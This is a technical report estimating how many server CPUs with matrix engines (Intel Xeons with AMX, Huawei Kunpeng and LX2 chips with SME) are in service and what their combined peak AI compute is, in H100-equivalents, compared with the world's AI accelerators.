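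Huawei's Kunpeng processors are the hardest to count because a shipment figure for "Kunpeng 920" would cover chips with and without matrix engines. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) lists "newer Kunpeng 920" processors among the server CPUs that support SME. But Huawei has used the name since 2019, and the original models follow an Armv8 version that predates SME.

Even for the newer models, the peak is uncertain by an order of magnitude. A chip with 64 cores at 2.6 GHz and 512-bit SME vectors would reach 170 TFLOP/s in BF16 if each core had its own full-rate unit, but only 21 TFLOP/s if eight cores shared each unit, and 11 TFLOP/s if each outer product also took two cycles. Chen and Chen's diagram of an SME processor shows one unit attached to a cluster of cores, but the software they describe runs on phones and PCs as well as servers, so the diagram doesn't establish how Kunpeng is built.

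### The LX2

The LX2 is much better documented. *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes 304 cores, all with SME, and a ZA store of 64 × 64 bytes, which means its SME vectors are 512 bits long. The chip has 304 cores because two of the 40 cores in each of its eight clusters are disabled, according to *TOP500 at ISC’26* (Cozma, 2026).

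*A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) attributes the processor's design to Huawei and the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It compares the processor's mix of ordinary, vector and matrix units to that of a Xeon with P-cores.

At the 1.6 GHz that Wang and colleagues give, one outer product per core per cycle would produce:

*BF16: 304 cores × 1,024 operations × 1.6 billion cycles per second = 498 TFLOP/s*

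The published peak is about half that, or about a quarter of an H100's. *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives 240 TFLOP/s for BF16 and FP16 and 960 TOP/s for INT8. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives 241.2 TFLOP/s for FP16.

The clock accounts for little of the difference. TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists the chip at 1.55 GHz, and this fits the published peaks better. At that speed the formula matches the LX2's ratings for FP64, the standard 64-bit floating-point format, and for INT8, but not for the formats in between:

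| Format | Calculated at one outer product per cycle | Published peak |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 60.3 TFLOP/s | 60.3 TFLOP/s |
| FP32 | 241 TFLOP/s | 120.6 TFLOP/s |
| BF16 and FP16 | 483 TFLOP/s | 240–241 TFLOP/s |
| INT8 | 965 TOP/s | 960 TOP/s |

The simplest explanation is that an FP32, BF16 or FP16 outer product takes two cycles. Each core would then do 512 BF16 operations per cycle, half of AMX's rate. Its INT8 rate is 2,048, the same as AMX's, so INT8 would be four times as fast as BF16. Halving the width of a format usually only doubles the speed.

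Dongarra's report lists 482.4 TFLOP/s in FP16 for a node, which is one of the machine's individual computers. A node has two LX2s, so this is the lower estimate for two chips, but it could be mistaken for the higher estimate for one chip, which is almost the same number.

Benchmark results suggest that the lower peak is correct, but they don't prove it. TOP500 lists the LX2 machine at 7.92 EFLOP/s (7.92 million TFLOP/s) on HPL-MxP, a benchmark that solves a large system of equations mostly in low precision. That is 175 TFLOP/s per chip if every chip took part, or 72 percent of the published FP16 peak and 36 percent of the higher estimate. The same machine reached 80 percent of its peak on the standard FP64 benchmark, so 72 percent looks more plausible for well-tuned code.

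An AI training run by Zhang and colleagues sustained 38 TFLOP/s per chip in BF16, which is too far below either peak to show which is correct. A good reason to accept the paper's peak of 240 TFLOP/s is that one of its co-authors, Yutong Lu, is the machine's chief designer.

One LX2 therefore provides 0.24 H100-equivalents in BF16 and 0.49 in INT8. It has about twice the BF16 peak of the 56-core Xeon Platinum 8480+, but it draws 690 watts, compared with the Xeon's limit of 350, so their BF16 peaks per watt are about equal.

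LineShine, the supercomputer that uses the chip, is at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen. It entered the TOP500 in first place in June 2026 and was still first in November. The list gives it 13,789,440 cores, which is 45,360 chips at 304 cores per chip. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation run on the machine, reports 22,680 two-chip nodes, which gives the same total. Zhang and colleagues used 40,960 chips in what they call a full-scale run, so the number in service may have grown since.

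For all 45,360 chips, the peaks are:

*BF16: 45,360 × 241 TFLOP/s = 10.9 EFLOP/s, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents*

*INT8: 45,360 × 960 TOP/s = 43.5 EOP/s, or about 22,000 H100-equivalents*

Dongarra gives a lower INT8 total of 40.2 EOP/s, but this is less than his per-node figure multiplied by the number of nodes.

LineShine has as much peak BF16 capacity as 95,000 of the 56-core Xeons. It belongs on a separate line of any total, because its owners built it for scientific computing and AI, not ordinary server work.

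### IBM Power and AMD

IBM has put matrix engines in its Power server processors since Power10 in 2021. They also work by outer products, but each BF16 instruction updates only a 4 × 4 block of totals and performs 64 operations, the same as SME with 128-bit vectors. But each of Power10's large cores has four such units, for a total of 256 BF16 operations per cycle. A 15-core chip at 4 GHz would peak at about 15 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 31 TOP/s in INT8, or 0.016 H100-equivalents.

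That is less than the peak of a 12-core Sapphire Rapids. IBM sells Power servers mainly for databases and large business systems, and it sells far fewer of them than Intel sells Xeons, so leaving them out would hardly change the total.

The EPYC processors from AMD, Intel's main rival in servers, have no matrix engine. Their AVX-512 vector instructions speed up BF16 and INT8 calculations, and Zen 5 chips can run these instructions on two full 512-bit units per core. Venice, the EPYC generation that AMD launched in 2026, appears to extend the vector instructions without adding a matrix engine.

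AMD's EPYC processors may gain a matrix engine in a later generation. In October 2025 an advisory group that Intel and AMD had set up announced ACE, a matrix extension for both companies' chips. No server processor with ACE appears to be on sale yet, so it adds nothing to the installed total. Once AMD adopts it, EPYC shipments will count too, and the total could grow much faster than it would from Intel's sales alone.

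### How much would vector-only chips add?

The line between vector units and matrix engines is less clear than it looks in the census. Arm added matrix-multiply instructions for ordinary vectors in Armv8.6, well before SME. The BF16 version multiplies a 2 × 4 block by a 4 × 2 block, each held in a 128-bit register. A definition of a matrix engine that covered any instruction for multiplying small blocks would include this one. The total excludes it because it runs on the core's general vector units and has no separate two-dimensional store for results.

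The rates are also much lower than AMX's. One of these BF16 instructions performs 16 multiply-and-adds, or 32 operations. If all four vector units in a Neoverse V2 or V3 core can start one every cycle, the core does 128 BF16 operations per cycle, an eighth of AMX's rate. The INT8 version does twice as many, which is also an eighth of AMX's INT8 rate. A Zen 5 core also does 128 BF16 operations per cycle, because each of its two vector units can do 32 multiply-and-adds.

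But vector-only chips often have more cores than Xeons and can usually run them faster than a Xeon runs AMX. The estimates below assume a clock of 3 GHz and vector units that are busy in every cycle:

| Processor | Cores | BF16 operations per core per cycle | BF16 peak | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9654 (Zen 4) | 96 | 64 | 18 TFLOP/s | 0.019 |
| Microsoft Cobalt 100 | 128 | 64 | 25 TFLOP/s | 0.025 |
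| NVIDIA Grace | 72 | 128 | 28 TFLOP/s | 0.028 |
| AWS Graviton4 | 96 | 128 | 37 TFLOP/s | 0.037 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Zen 5) | 128 | 128 | 49 TFLOP/s | 0.050 |
| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | 192 | 51 TFLOP/s | 0.051 |
| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 128 | 52 TFLOP/s | 0.053 |
| AWS Graviton5 | 192 | 128 | 74 TFLOP/s | 0.075 |

The largest of these have a peak BF16 throughput close to that of a mid-sized Xeon with AMX. A Graviton5, which has no matrix engine, has about 90 percent of the BF16 peak of a 40-core Sapphire Rapids at 2 GHz.

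These eight chips average about 40 TFLOP/s, so a million of them would add roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 104,000 for a million 50-core Xeons with AMX. If the fleet had one recent vector-only chip for every such Xeon, counting vector units would raise the total by about 40 percent, or about 80 percent with two for every Xeon. The increase would be half as large if only half of the vector units could run these instructions at once. Older chips would add less, since many have no BF16 instructions and must use FP32.

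Chips with matrix engines also have vector units, and a program can sometimes use both at once. In a test by Chen and Chen, SME units alone reached 2.92 TFLOP/s on FP16 matrices, ordinary cores alone reached 1.85, and both together reached 4.27, nearly the sum. The gain would be smaller on the LX2, where SME's peak is about four times that of the standard vector instructions, according to Wang and colleagues. Using both would therefore add at most about a quarter, and less if the extra heat forced the chip to slow down.

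## How many of these processors are in service, and how many cores do they have?

At the end of September 2026, roughly 23 million Xeons with AMX were in service, with about 30 cores each, or some 690 million cores in all. The number of Xeons could plausibly be from 14 to 32 million. Huawei's Kunpeng chips with SME add perhaps half a million processors, on much weaker evidence. The estimate starts from total shipments of server CPUs and subtracts the chips that have no matrix engine. Some of these deductions are based on data and others on assumptions.

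### Server CPU shipments since 2023

Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026) reports that 8.13 million server CPUs shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 6.59 million a year earlier. Intel had 65.9 percent of the latest total and AMD had 34.1 percent. These shares add up to 100 percent, so the count covers only x86 chips, the family that Intel and AMD make, and excludes Arm chips.

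For most other quarters, the firm's free releases give only growth rates, but those are enough to fill the gaps. Peddie's *Q4’25 client CPU shipments up 2.7% from Q3’25* reports growth of 6.5 percent over the previous quarter, which raises the total from 6.59 million to 7.02 million. Peddie's *First-quarter client CPU shipments decreased -15% from last quarter* (2026) reports growth of 3 percent, which brings it to 7.23 million. Peddie's *Second-quarter client CPU shipments increased 9.4% from last quarter* reports growth of 8 percent, which brings it to 7.81 million, almost exactly the published 7.83 million.

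Year-on-year changes give shipments for earlier quarters in the same way. Peddie's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments increased 2.2% from last quarter* reports that shipments in the third quarter of 2025 were 13.6 percent higher than a year earlier, so shipments in the third quarter of 2024 were about 5.8 million. Dow's *PC client CPU shipments decreased in Q1’24 by -9.4% sequentially* reports that shipments in the first quarter of 2024 were 17 percent lower than a year earlier, which puts the first quarter of 2023 at 6.1 million.

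The releases contain a few errors. The most important is in Dow's *2nd-quarter client CPU shipments slipped -5%, up 11% from last year*, which gives the yearly change in server CPUs as a rise of 3.8 percent in one place and a fall of 15 percent in another. The fall is more believable because it puts the second quarter of 2023 at 6.2 million, close to the neighbouring quarters' 6.1 and 5.7 million, while the rise would put it at 5.1 million. If the rise is correct, the total for 2023 is about 1.1 million too high.

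| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total | Intel's share | Intel's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 23.8 | 79% | 18.8 |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 22.3 | 75% | 16.8 |
| 2025 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 7.0 | 26.4 | 72% | 19.0 |
| 2026 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 8.1 | – | 23.2 | 66% | 15.4 |

The chip counts add up to about 96 million server CPUs, 70 million of them from Intel. The counts are in millions, and the totals come from unrounded figures.

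Intel's share in each quarter is 100 percent minus AMD's. Digital Engineering's *Q3 Client CPU shipments Up From Last Quarter* gives AMD 24.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024, and Peddie's *4th-quarter client CPU shipments increased 8% from last quarter* (2025) gives it 25.2 percent in the fourth. For later quarters, Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* reproduces data from Mercury Research, the other main tracker of this market, which put AMD at 27.2 percent at the start of 2025, 28.8 percent at the end of 2025 and 33.2 percent in early 2026.

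AMD's share of server chips is least certain for 2023. Wccftech reports that it rose by 5.6 percentage points in the year to mid-2024, so it must have been about 19 percent in mid-2023. An average of 21 percent for 2023 allows for some growth in the second half.

### What the trackers count as a server CPU

Mercury's and Jon Peddie Research's figures agree closely. *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Mercury gives AMD 35.5 percent of server CPUs for the third quarter of 2026. Jon Peddie Research gives it 34.1 percent, a difference of little more than 100,000 Intel chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel reclaims overall CPU market share for the first time since 2025* reports Mercury's growth rate for the year as 20 percent, while the rate calculated from Jon Peddie Research's figures is 23 percent.

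Both counts seem to include many chips that do not go into ordinary servers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. According to a note quoted on the TechPowerUp forum, Mercury counts every server-class x86 processor, including those in network and storage equipment, while the research firm IDC counts only traditional servers. Peddie suspected that networking and storage chips contributed to Intel's strong second quarter in 2026.

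The number of such chips must be large. *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Dean McCarron, Mercury's president, put combined 2025 shipments of AMD's EPYC and Intel's Xeon SP at nearly 20 million. Xeon SP (Xeon Scalable Processor) is Intel's main server line. Jon Peddie Research's rates imply 26.4 million server CPUs for the same year, so more than 6 million were neither EPYC nor Xeon SP.

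Arm's share is less certain, with two figures reported for the first quarter of 2026. Techzine's *AMD gains ground in servers thanks to AI boom* cites Mercury for 13.2 percent of server CPUs, with NVIDIA's Grace as a major source of growth. The other figure, 17.7 percent, roughly matches TweakTown's *AMD EPYC dominates the server market with a record 46.2% revenue share*, which gives AMD 27.4 percent of server chips in that quarter instead of 33.2 percent. AMD's share would drop by that much if Arm chips were added to the total and made up about 17.5 percent of it.

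With 7.2 million x86 chips in the quarter, an Arm share of 13.2 percent equals 1.1 million chips, and 17.7 percent equals nearly 1.6 million. The higher figure probably includes about 450,000 additional Arm chips, though it isn't clear which ones. A narrower definition of x86 servers could also raise Arm's share to about 17 percent without any more Arm chips, but it would raise AMD's share of the combined total to more than 36 percent, which contradicts TweakTown's figure.

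The dispute barely affects the count of matrix engines, since the big Western Arm chips have none. It matters only when someone applies a share to the wrong total. For example, reading AMD's 27.4 percent as a share of x86 chips would overstate Intel's count by 420,000 chips in a single quarter.

IDC's tracker counts complete machines, so a server with two CPUs counts once. Seminara and Fernandez (2026) define these machines as multiuser devices that deliver services over a network. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) reports 15.4 percent growth in server units for the second quarter of 2026, while Jon Peddie Research reports 22 percent for CPUs. Manufacturers may have bought CPUs ahead of need, but the different definitions could explain the gap just as well.

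### From Intel's server chips to its main line

Nearly all Xeons with AMX belong to the main line, so only that line matters here. AMD shipped about 7.4 million server chips in 2025. If all of them were EPYCs, then by McCarron's figure Intel shipped at most 12.6 million main-line Xeons that year, or 66 percent of its 19.0 million server chips.

The other third would be processors for network and storage equipment and small servers, such as the low-end Xeon 6300 series, which has no AMX. Some of Intel's newest networking chips have AMX, so excluding the whole group slightly understates the count.

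The estimate that the main line makes up 66 percent of Intel's chips could be too high or too low. The share would be 61 percent if "nearly 20 million" meant 19 million, and 72 percent if a million of AMD's chips were also outside McCarron's figure. The estimate applies the 2025 percentage to every year, although Intel's mix has surely changed. The Tom's Hardware article *AMD continues to chip away at Intel's x86 market share* describes one such change in the third quarter of 2025, when Intel moved manufacturing capacity from entry-level and embedded chips to server processors.

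Applied to the 70 million Intel chips shipped since the start of 2023, 66 percent gives about 46 million main-line Xeons.

### How many of them have AMX?

Intel does not publish shipments by generation, so the split has to be estimated from launch dates and scattered statements. Sapphire Rapids, the first generation with AMX, went on sale in January 2023, and Intel shipped the millionth one later that year. A million chips would be only 8 percent of that year's main-line Xeons. The full-year total must be higher, but most buyers were clearly still choosing older models. Buyers switch slowly because each new generation needs a new motherboard or at least months of testing.

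By 2024 Emerald Rapids was also on sale, and it fits the same motherboards as Sapphire Rapids. Granite Rapids followed, and its mainstream models arrived in 2025. Kechichian's presentation lists Xeon 6 in the cloud servers of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and as the host CPU in NVIDIA's AI systems. These customers buy in volume, so processors with AMX probably made up a large majority of main-line sales by 2026.

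In October 2025, Intel told investors that it lacked manufacturing capacity on both Intel 7, the process it uses for Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids, and the older Intel 10, which it uses for Ice Lake. The Intel 10 shortage suggests that customers were still ordering chips without AMX nearly three years after Sapphire Rapids appeared.

Chips with efficiency cores have to be subtracted separately. Sierra Forest went on sale in 2024. Its successor, the Xeon 6+, had been out for only four months by the end of September 2026, and some equipment built around it will come later, such as Samsung's system for mobile networks, which is planned for early 2027.

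The percentages below are assumptions that fit these facts. They are not reported figures.

| Year | Main-line Xeons shipped | Older generations | Efficiency cores | With AMX | Chips with AMX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.4 million | 80% | 0% | 20% | 2.5 million |
| 2024 | 11.1 million | 48% | 2% | 50% | 5.5 million |
| 2025 | 12.6 million | 25% | 5% | 70% | 8.8 million |
| 2026, to September | 10.2 million | 12% | 8% | 80% | 8.1 million |

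The total is about 25 million chips with AMX, two thirds of them shipped since the start of 2025. The percentages for the last two years therefore affect the total most. Lowering both by ten points reduces it by 2.3 million chips, while halving the 2023 percentage reduces it by only 1.2 million.

A low estimate is 17 million processors, assuming that AMX was in 12, 35, 55 and 65 percent of main-line Xeons in the four periods and that the main line was 61 percent of Intel's server chips. A high estimate is 33 million, assuming AMX shares of 30, 65, 82 and 90 percent and a main line of 72 percent.

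### Unsold stock and retired servers

A chip that Intel has shipped may still be in a warehouse, in a half-built server or on its way to a data centre. Intel shipped about 2.8 million chips with AMX in the third quarter of 2026. The central estimate subtracts half of these, or 1.4 million, on the assumption that a chip typically takes about six weeks, or half a quarter, to enter service. The number not yet in service is unlikely to be much larger, because demand for server CPUs exceeded supply, according to Jon Peddie Research.

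The count also leaves out shipments after September. At the third quarter's pace, Intel would have shipped nearly 2 million more chips with AMX in October and November.

Few servers with AMX have been retired, because the oldest are less than four years old and large owners keep servers for longer than that. Alphabet and Microsoft have been depreciating servers over six years, and Meta over five and a half. These periods are only a rough guide to when servers are retired, since a company may scrap a machine early to free power and space or keep using it after it is fully depreciated.

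Intel evidently expects many customers to have six-year-old servers in use. To promote the Xeon 6+, Kechichian's presentation compares 100 new servers with the 960 older ones they could replace, which use the Xeon Gold 6258R, a chip from 2020.

The central estimate therefore removes only 2 percent of the chips, or half a million, for early failures and replacements, leaving 23 million in service. The low estimate assumes a full quarter's stock and 5 percent retired, which gives 14 million. The high estimate assumes about two weeks' stock and no retirements, which gives 32 million. Retirements will matter much more in a 2029 count, when the first large cohorts will be five or six years old.

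### Does Intel's figure of 63 million count servers or sockets?

One of Kechichian's slides also shows a total installed base of "63Mu" of x86 equipment in 2025 and 76Mu in 2030, which can serve as a check. The "u" presumably stands for units, but the slide doesn't define it. If a unit is a server with one or two CPUs, the upper limit on the number of CPUs is much higher than if it is a single socket.

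The installed base of 63 million is unlikely to be a count of sockets. Based on Jon Peddie Research's rates, Intel and AMD shipped 72.5 million server CPUs from 2023 through 2025. If only 63 million sockets were installed, every older chip and nearly 10 million of the newer ones would have to be out of service.

Even if Intel left out chips for network and storage equipment, this reading would mean that server CPUs last less than three and a half years on average, far less than the five or six years for which large owners plan. Without those chips, three years of shipments come to about 55 million, so the other 8 million would have to come from 2022. Sales were higher then. Peddie's *PC CPU shipments increased by 9% sequentially from last quarter* reports that shipments in late 2023 were 26 percent below the level of a year before. At the late-2022 rate, 8 million main-line chips would take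 only about four months to ship.

The 63 million are almost certainly servers. IT Jungle (2021) cites an IDC figure of just under 3.3 million servers shipped in the last quarter of 2020. In *Global server market, 1Q 2026*, Hsiao forecasts shipments of more than 5 million for the second quarter of 2026. At the earlier rate, 63 million servers would be 4.8 years of shipments, and at the later rate 3.2 years. Most of the intervening years were probably closer to the earlier rate, since sales slumped in 2023 and the steep growth is recent. The same slide also includes a prediction that x86 will make up 80 percent of the worldwide "server install base".

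Comparing that figure with the estimate also requires the number of CPUs per server. Hsiao's forecast and IDC's growth rate suggest that around 4.3 million servers shipped in the second quarter of 2025, or about 17 million for the year. Perhaps a tenth of them used Arm chips. Intel and AMD shipped nearly 20 million main-line processors that year, so the average x86 server had about 1.3. At that ratio, the 63 million servers would contain about 82 million sockets.

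By the central estimate, Intel had shipped nearly 17 million chips with AMX by the end of 2025, enough for about 13 million servers. Those servers would make up a fifth of the installed base, or 28 percent by the high estimate. Intel's figure is therefore consistent with all three estimates and too imprecise to show which is most accurate. It does show that most x86 servers in use in 2025 lacked a matrix engine.

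### What Intel earns per chip

Average core counts are even harder to find than shipments by generation, but Intel's revenue suggests that its typical server chip is not a high-core-count model. In the third quarter of 2025, its data-centre group took in about $4.1 billion and shipped roughly 4.7 million server chips, or about $870 per chip. At launch, Intel listed the 56-core Xeon Platinum 8480+ at about $10,700, more than twelve times as much.

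Several things distort this comparison, and they do not all pull in the same direction:

- The shipments include cheap chips for network and storage equipment. But even if these had brought in nothing at all, the $4.1 billion would come to only about $1,300 for each main-line Xeon.
- The group also sells products other than CPUs, so its revenue from each CPU is lower than the division suggests.
- Intel may book some of the chips that the trackers count in another part of its business. The group's real revenue per chip would then be higher.
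- Cloud companies negotiate large discounts that are not public. A low average price can hide many big chips.

Mercury's estimates cover only revenue from server CPUs, so they avoid the problems with Intel's accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD had 33.2 percent of x86 server chips but 46.2 percent of the revenue, so it earned about 1.7 times as much per chip as Intel. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference to AMD's higher prices and the popularity of its models with many cores. Intel's average revenue per chip therefore really is low, at least partly because it sells smaller chips.

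How much smaller depends mainly on the discounts. If the cheap third of Intel's server chips sold for $200 each in the third quarter of 2025, the main-line Xeons would have averaged about $1,200. Suppose these came in two sizes, smaller ones averaging 20 cores and priced at $700, and large ones averaging 50 cores. For comparison, Intel's launch prices were about $560 for a 12-core Sapphire Rapids and $2,100 for one of the cheaper 32-core models.

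The share of large chips follows from the price that customers paid for them:

*share of large chips = (average price − $700) ÷ (price of a large chip − $700)*

If large chips sold for $5,350, half the list price of the 8480+, they could have made up only 11 percent of sales, and the average would be 23 cores. At a quarter of the list price, they could have made up 25 percent, and the average would be 28 cores.

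The same calculation gives more cores for 2026. Analytics Insight's *AMD Server CPU Revenue Share Hits Record 46.2% as Intel Faces Pressure* puts the first-quarter revenue of Intel's data-centre group at about $5.1 billion, or $1,060 per server chip. On the same assumptions, a main-line Xeon generated about $1,500 in revenue.

| What customers paid for a large chip | Large chips, Q3 2025 | Average cores, Q3 2025 | Large chips, Q1 2026 | Average cores, Q1 2026 |
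|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of list price | 11% | 23 | 17% | 25 |
| A quarter of list price | 25% | 28 | 41% | 32 |
| A fifth of list price | 35% | 30 | 56% | 37 |

Some of the increase may come from higher prices rather than bigger chips, since demand exceeded supply. The trend continued in the second quarter, when the group's revenue was 59 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* (Martin, 2026). Intel's server chip shipments grew by only about 12 percent in that time, so revenue per chip rose by more than 40 percent. The average core count is unlikely to have risen as fast.

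An average of 30 cores is a reasonable central value for Xeons with AMX. It is slightly above the middle of the 2025 results because main-line sales still included older chips with fewer cores, and because a third of the AMX fleet dates from 2026. The low value of 22 cores would mean large chips are rare and customers pay close to half the list price. The high value of 40 would mean two thirds of the chips are large, which is possible only if cloud companies buy most of them and pay a fifth of the list price or less.

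The typical Xeon with AMX has far fewer cores than the 56-core model often used in benchmarks. Assuming an average of 56 cores would overstate the total number of cores by nearly 90 percent.

### Kunpeng chips with SME

There is too little evidence to properly estimate the number of Huawei Kunpeng processors with matrix engines. No public count appears to separate the newer Kunpeng 920 models, which have SME, from the 2019 models, which lack it. Figures for Chinese servers do not help either, because they typically count machines or revenue by manufacturer, and one manufacturer may sell servers with several kinds of CPU.

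Mercury's figures for Arm server chips allow a rough estimate of how many Kunpeng chips with SME are in service. In early 2026, all makers of Arm server chips together shipped between 1.1 and 1.6 million in a quarter. NVIDIA, Amazon and other Western companies accounted for much of that, and Techzine reports that the total had nearly doubled in a year. If Kunpeng had a tenth of the lower figure, Huawei would ship about 110,000 chips a quarter, or 1.1 million over ten quarters. If about half of those were newer models, about half a million Kunpeng chips with SME would now be in service.

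Each step of that calculation is a guess. Mercury may not count Kunpeng fully, or at all, in which case its total is not an upper limit on Huawei's sales. The low estimate of 100,000 chips assumes that the older models still dominate. The high estimate of 1.5 million assumes that Huawei ships about 300,000 chips a quarter, half of them with SME.

The Kunpeng estimates assume 64 cores per chip, with a range of 48 to 80. If the cores share SME units, there are fewer matrix engines than cores.

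Even so, Kunpeng can hardly change the total, because the high estimate for it is only about a tenth of the low estimate for Xeons with AMX. The LX2 chips in LineShine are far fewer, but their number is well established.

### The inventory

The low and high columns each combine assumptions that all err in the same direction, so the true values are more likely to be near the centre than near either end. The Xeon and Kunpeng rows are for the end of September 2026. For the LX2, the low value is the number of chips in the large training run by Zhang and colleagues, and the other values come from the latest TOP500 entry.

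| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xeons with AMX** | | | |
| Sockets shipped since 2023 | 17 million | 25 million | 33 million |
| Sockets in service | 14 million | 23 million | 32 million |
| Average cores per socket | 22 | 30 | 40 |
| Cores in service | 310 million | 690 million | 1,280 million |
| **Kunpeng 920 with SME** | | | |
| Sockets in service | 0.1 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 million |
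| Average cores per socket | 48 | 64 | 80 |
| Cores in service | 5 million | 32 million | 120 million |
| **LX2 with SME** | | | |
| Sockets in service | 40,960 | 45,360 | 45,360 |
| Cores per socket | 304 | 304 | 304 |
| Cores in service | 12.5 million | 13.8 million | 13.8 million |

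## What is the total on paper, and how does it compare with the world's AI accelerators?

On paper, the matrix engines in server CPUs can perform about 1.4 × 10^21 BF16 operations per second, as many as 1.45 million H100s. That is about 4 percent of the peak capacity of the AI accelerators in operation. The ratio has more than halved since the end of 2023, because accelerator sales have grown much faster than sales of Xeons with AMX.

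### From cores to operations per second

The total on paper is the number of Xeon cores with AMX, taken from the inventory, multiplied by the operations each core performs per cycle (1,024 in BF16 or 2,048 in INT8) and by the clock speed during matrix work. The central case uses 2.0 GHz, the working value for large Sapphire Rapids chips. The low case uses 1.5 GHz, about midway between the AMX base clock and the all-core AMX turbo of the 86-core Xeon 698X. The high case uses 2.5 GHz, because chips with fewer cores usually run faster.

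For BF16, the three cases are:

*Low: 310 million cores × 1,024 operations × 1.5 billion cycles per second = 0.48 × 10^21 FLOP/s*

*Central: 690 million cores × 1,024 operations × 2.0 billion cycles per second = 1.41 × 10^21 FLOP/s*

*High: 1,280 million cores × 1,024 operations × 2.5 billion cycles per second = 3.28 × 10^21 FLOP/s*

For INT8, each core does twice as many operations per cycle:

*Low: 310 million cores × 2,048 operations × 1.5 billion cycles per second = 0.95 × 10^21 OP/s*

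*Central: 690 million cores × 2,048 operations × 2.0 billion cycles per second = 2.83 × 10^21 OP/s*

*High: 1,280 million cores × 2,048 operations × 2.5 billion cycles per second = 6.55 × 10^21 OP/s*

The Xeons' combined peak equals that of 0.48 million H100s in the low case, 1.43 million in the central case and 3.3 million in the high case, using the H100's dense ratings of 989 TFLOP/s in BF16 and 1,979 TOP/s in INT8. The result is the same in both formats because the H100's rate, like the Xeons', doubles from BF16 to INT8. An average Xeon with 30 cores peaks at 61 TFLOP/s in BF16, so about 16 of them match one H100.

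The clock speed in this calculation must be averaged over cores, not chips. Suppose two thirds of the Xeons have 20 cores and run AMX at 2.4 GHz, while the rest have 50 cores and run it at 1.9 GHz. The average chip then runs at 2.23 GHz, but the average core runs at 2.12 GHz, because more than half of the cores are in the slower chips. Using the chip average would overstate the total by about 5 percent.

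### Which input matters most?

The number of sockets affects the answer most. In the table, one input varies at a time while the other two stay at their central values.

| Input | Range | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Sockets in service | 14 to 32 million | 0.87 to 1.99 million |
| Average cores per socket | 22 to 40 | 1.05 to 1.91 million |
| Clock during matrix work | 1.5 to 2.5 GHz | 1.07 to 1.79 million |

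Most of the uncertainty about sockets comes from the share of main-line Xeons that have AMX. The low and high estimates of that share give 19 million and 30 million chips shipped, compared with 25 million when every input is at its central value. Uncertainty about how many of Intel's server chips belong to the main line matters less, giving a range of 23 to 27 million. Xeon shipment figures by generation from Intel would therefore improve the estimate more than any other single figure.

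If the errors in the three inputs are independent, a more realistic range is 0.75 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The low end is proportionally further from the central value than the high end is, mainly because the same is true of the low and high socket counts.

### The share from SME

Chips with SME add about 22,000 H100-equivalents in BF16 and 33,000 in INT8, or 1.5 and 2.3 percent of the Xeon total. The LX2 chips in the LineShine supercomputer provide 11,000 of these in BF16 and 22,000 in INT8.

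Huawei's Kunpeng chips provide the other 11,000 in each format. This estimate assumes 500,000 chips with 64 cores at 2.6 GHz, in which eight cores share each full-rate 512-bit SME unit. The low estimate of 800 assumes 100,000 chips with 48 cores, the same sharing of SME units, and two cycles for each outer product. The high estimate of 320,000 assumes 1.5 million chips with 80 cores and a full-rate unit in every core.

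The high estimate for Kunpeng is 400 times the low one and would add more than a fifth to the central total. Kunpeng can therefore be a small share of sockets and still matter for capacity, but only if the assumptions about sales, core counts and SME units are all at the favourable end. A description of how Huawei connects the SME units to the cores would remove much of this uncertainty.

### How Epoch AI counts accelerators

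No chip company regularly publishes how many accelerators it sells, so Epoch AI has to estimate those numbers too, usually by dividing revenue by price.

NVIDIA reports quarterly revenue for data-centre computing products. Epoch AI uses the company's comments to investors to split this revenue among chip models, then divides each share by an estimated price to estimate the number of chips. At $25,000 each, for example, $1 billion of H100 revenue represents 40,000 chips. Prices vary by customer and date, and some of the revenue comes from complete servers, so Epoch AI uses a price range for each model. For the H100 and the similar H200, the range was $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025.

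Google's TPUs take more steps to estimate, because Google buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, which reports revenue from all its AI chips together. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue in 2025 was about $20 billion. Custom accelerators made up roughly 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, and Google accounted for about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. If a chip costs $1,000 to make and the margin is 60 percent, Google would pay $2,500.

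AMD combines its accelerators and EPYC server CPUs in one revenue figure, so Epoch AI has to separate them. AMD has said that its accelerators brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, which is one of the few firm numbers available. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree widely. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while the US Commerce Department put the figure at 200,000. For Amazon, Epoch AI mainly uses the company's disclosure that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026.

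Epoch AI then converts these counts to H100-equivalents using 8-bit rates, which can be for INT8 or FP8. Of the two, AMX currently supports only INT8, so the comparison counts some accelerator capacity in a format that today's Xeons can't use. Using BF16 rates instead would usually make little difference, because most accelerators, like AMX, run 16-bit formats at half their 8-bit rate.

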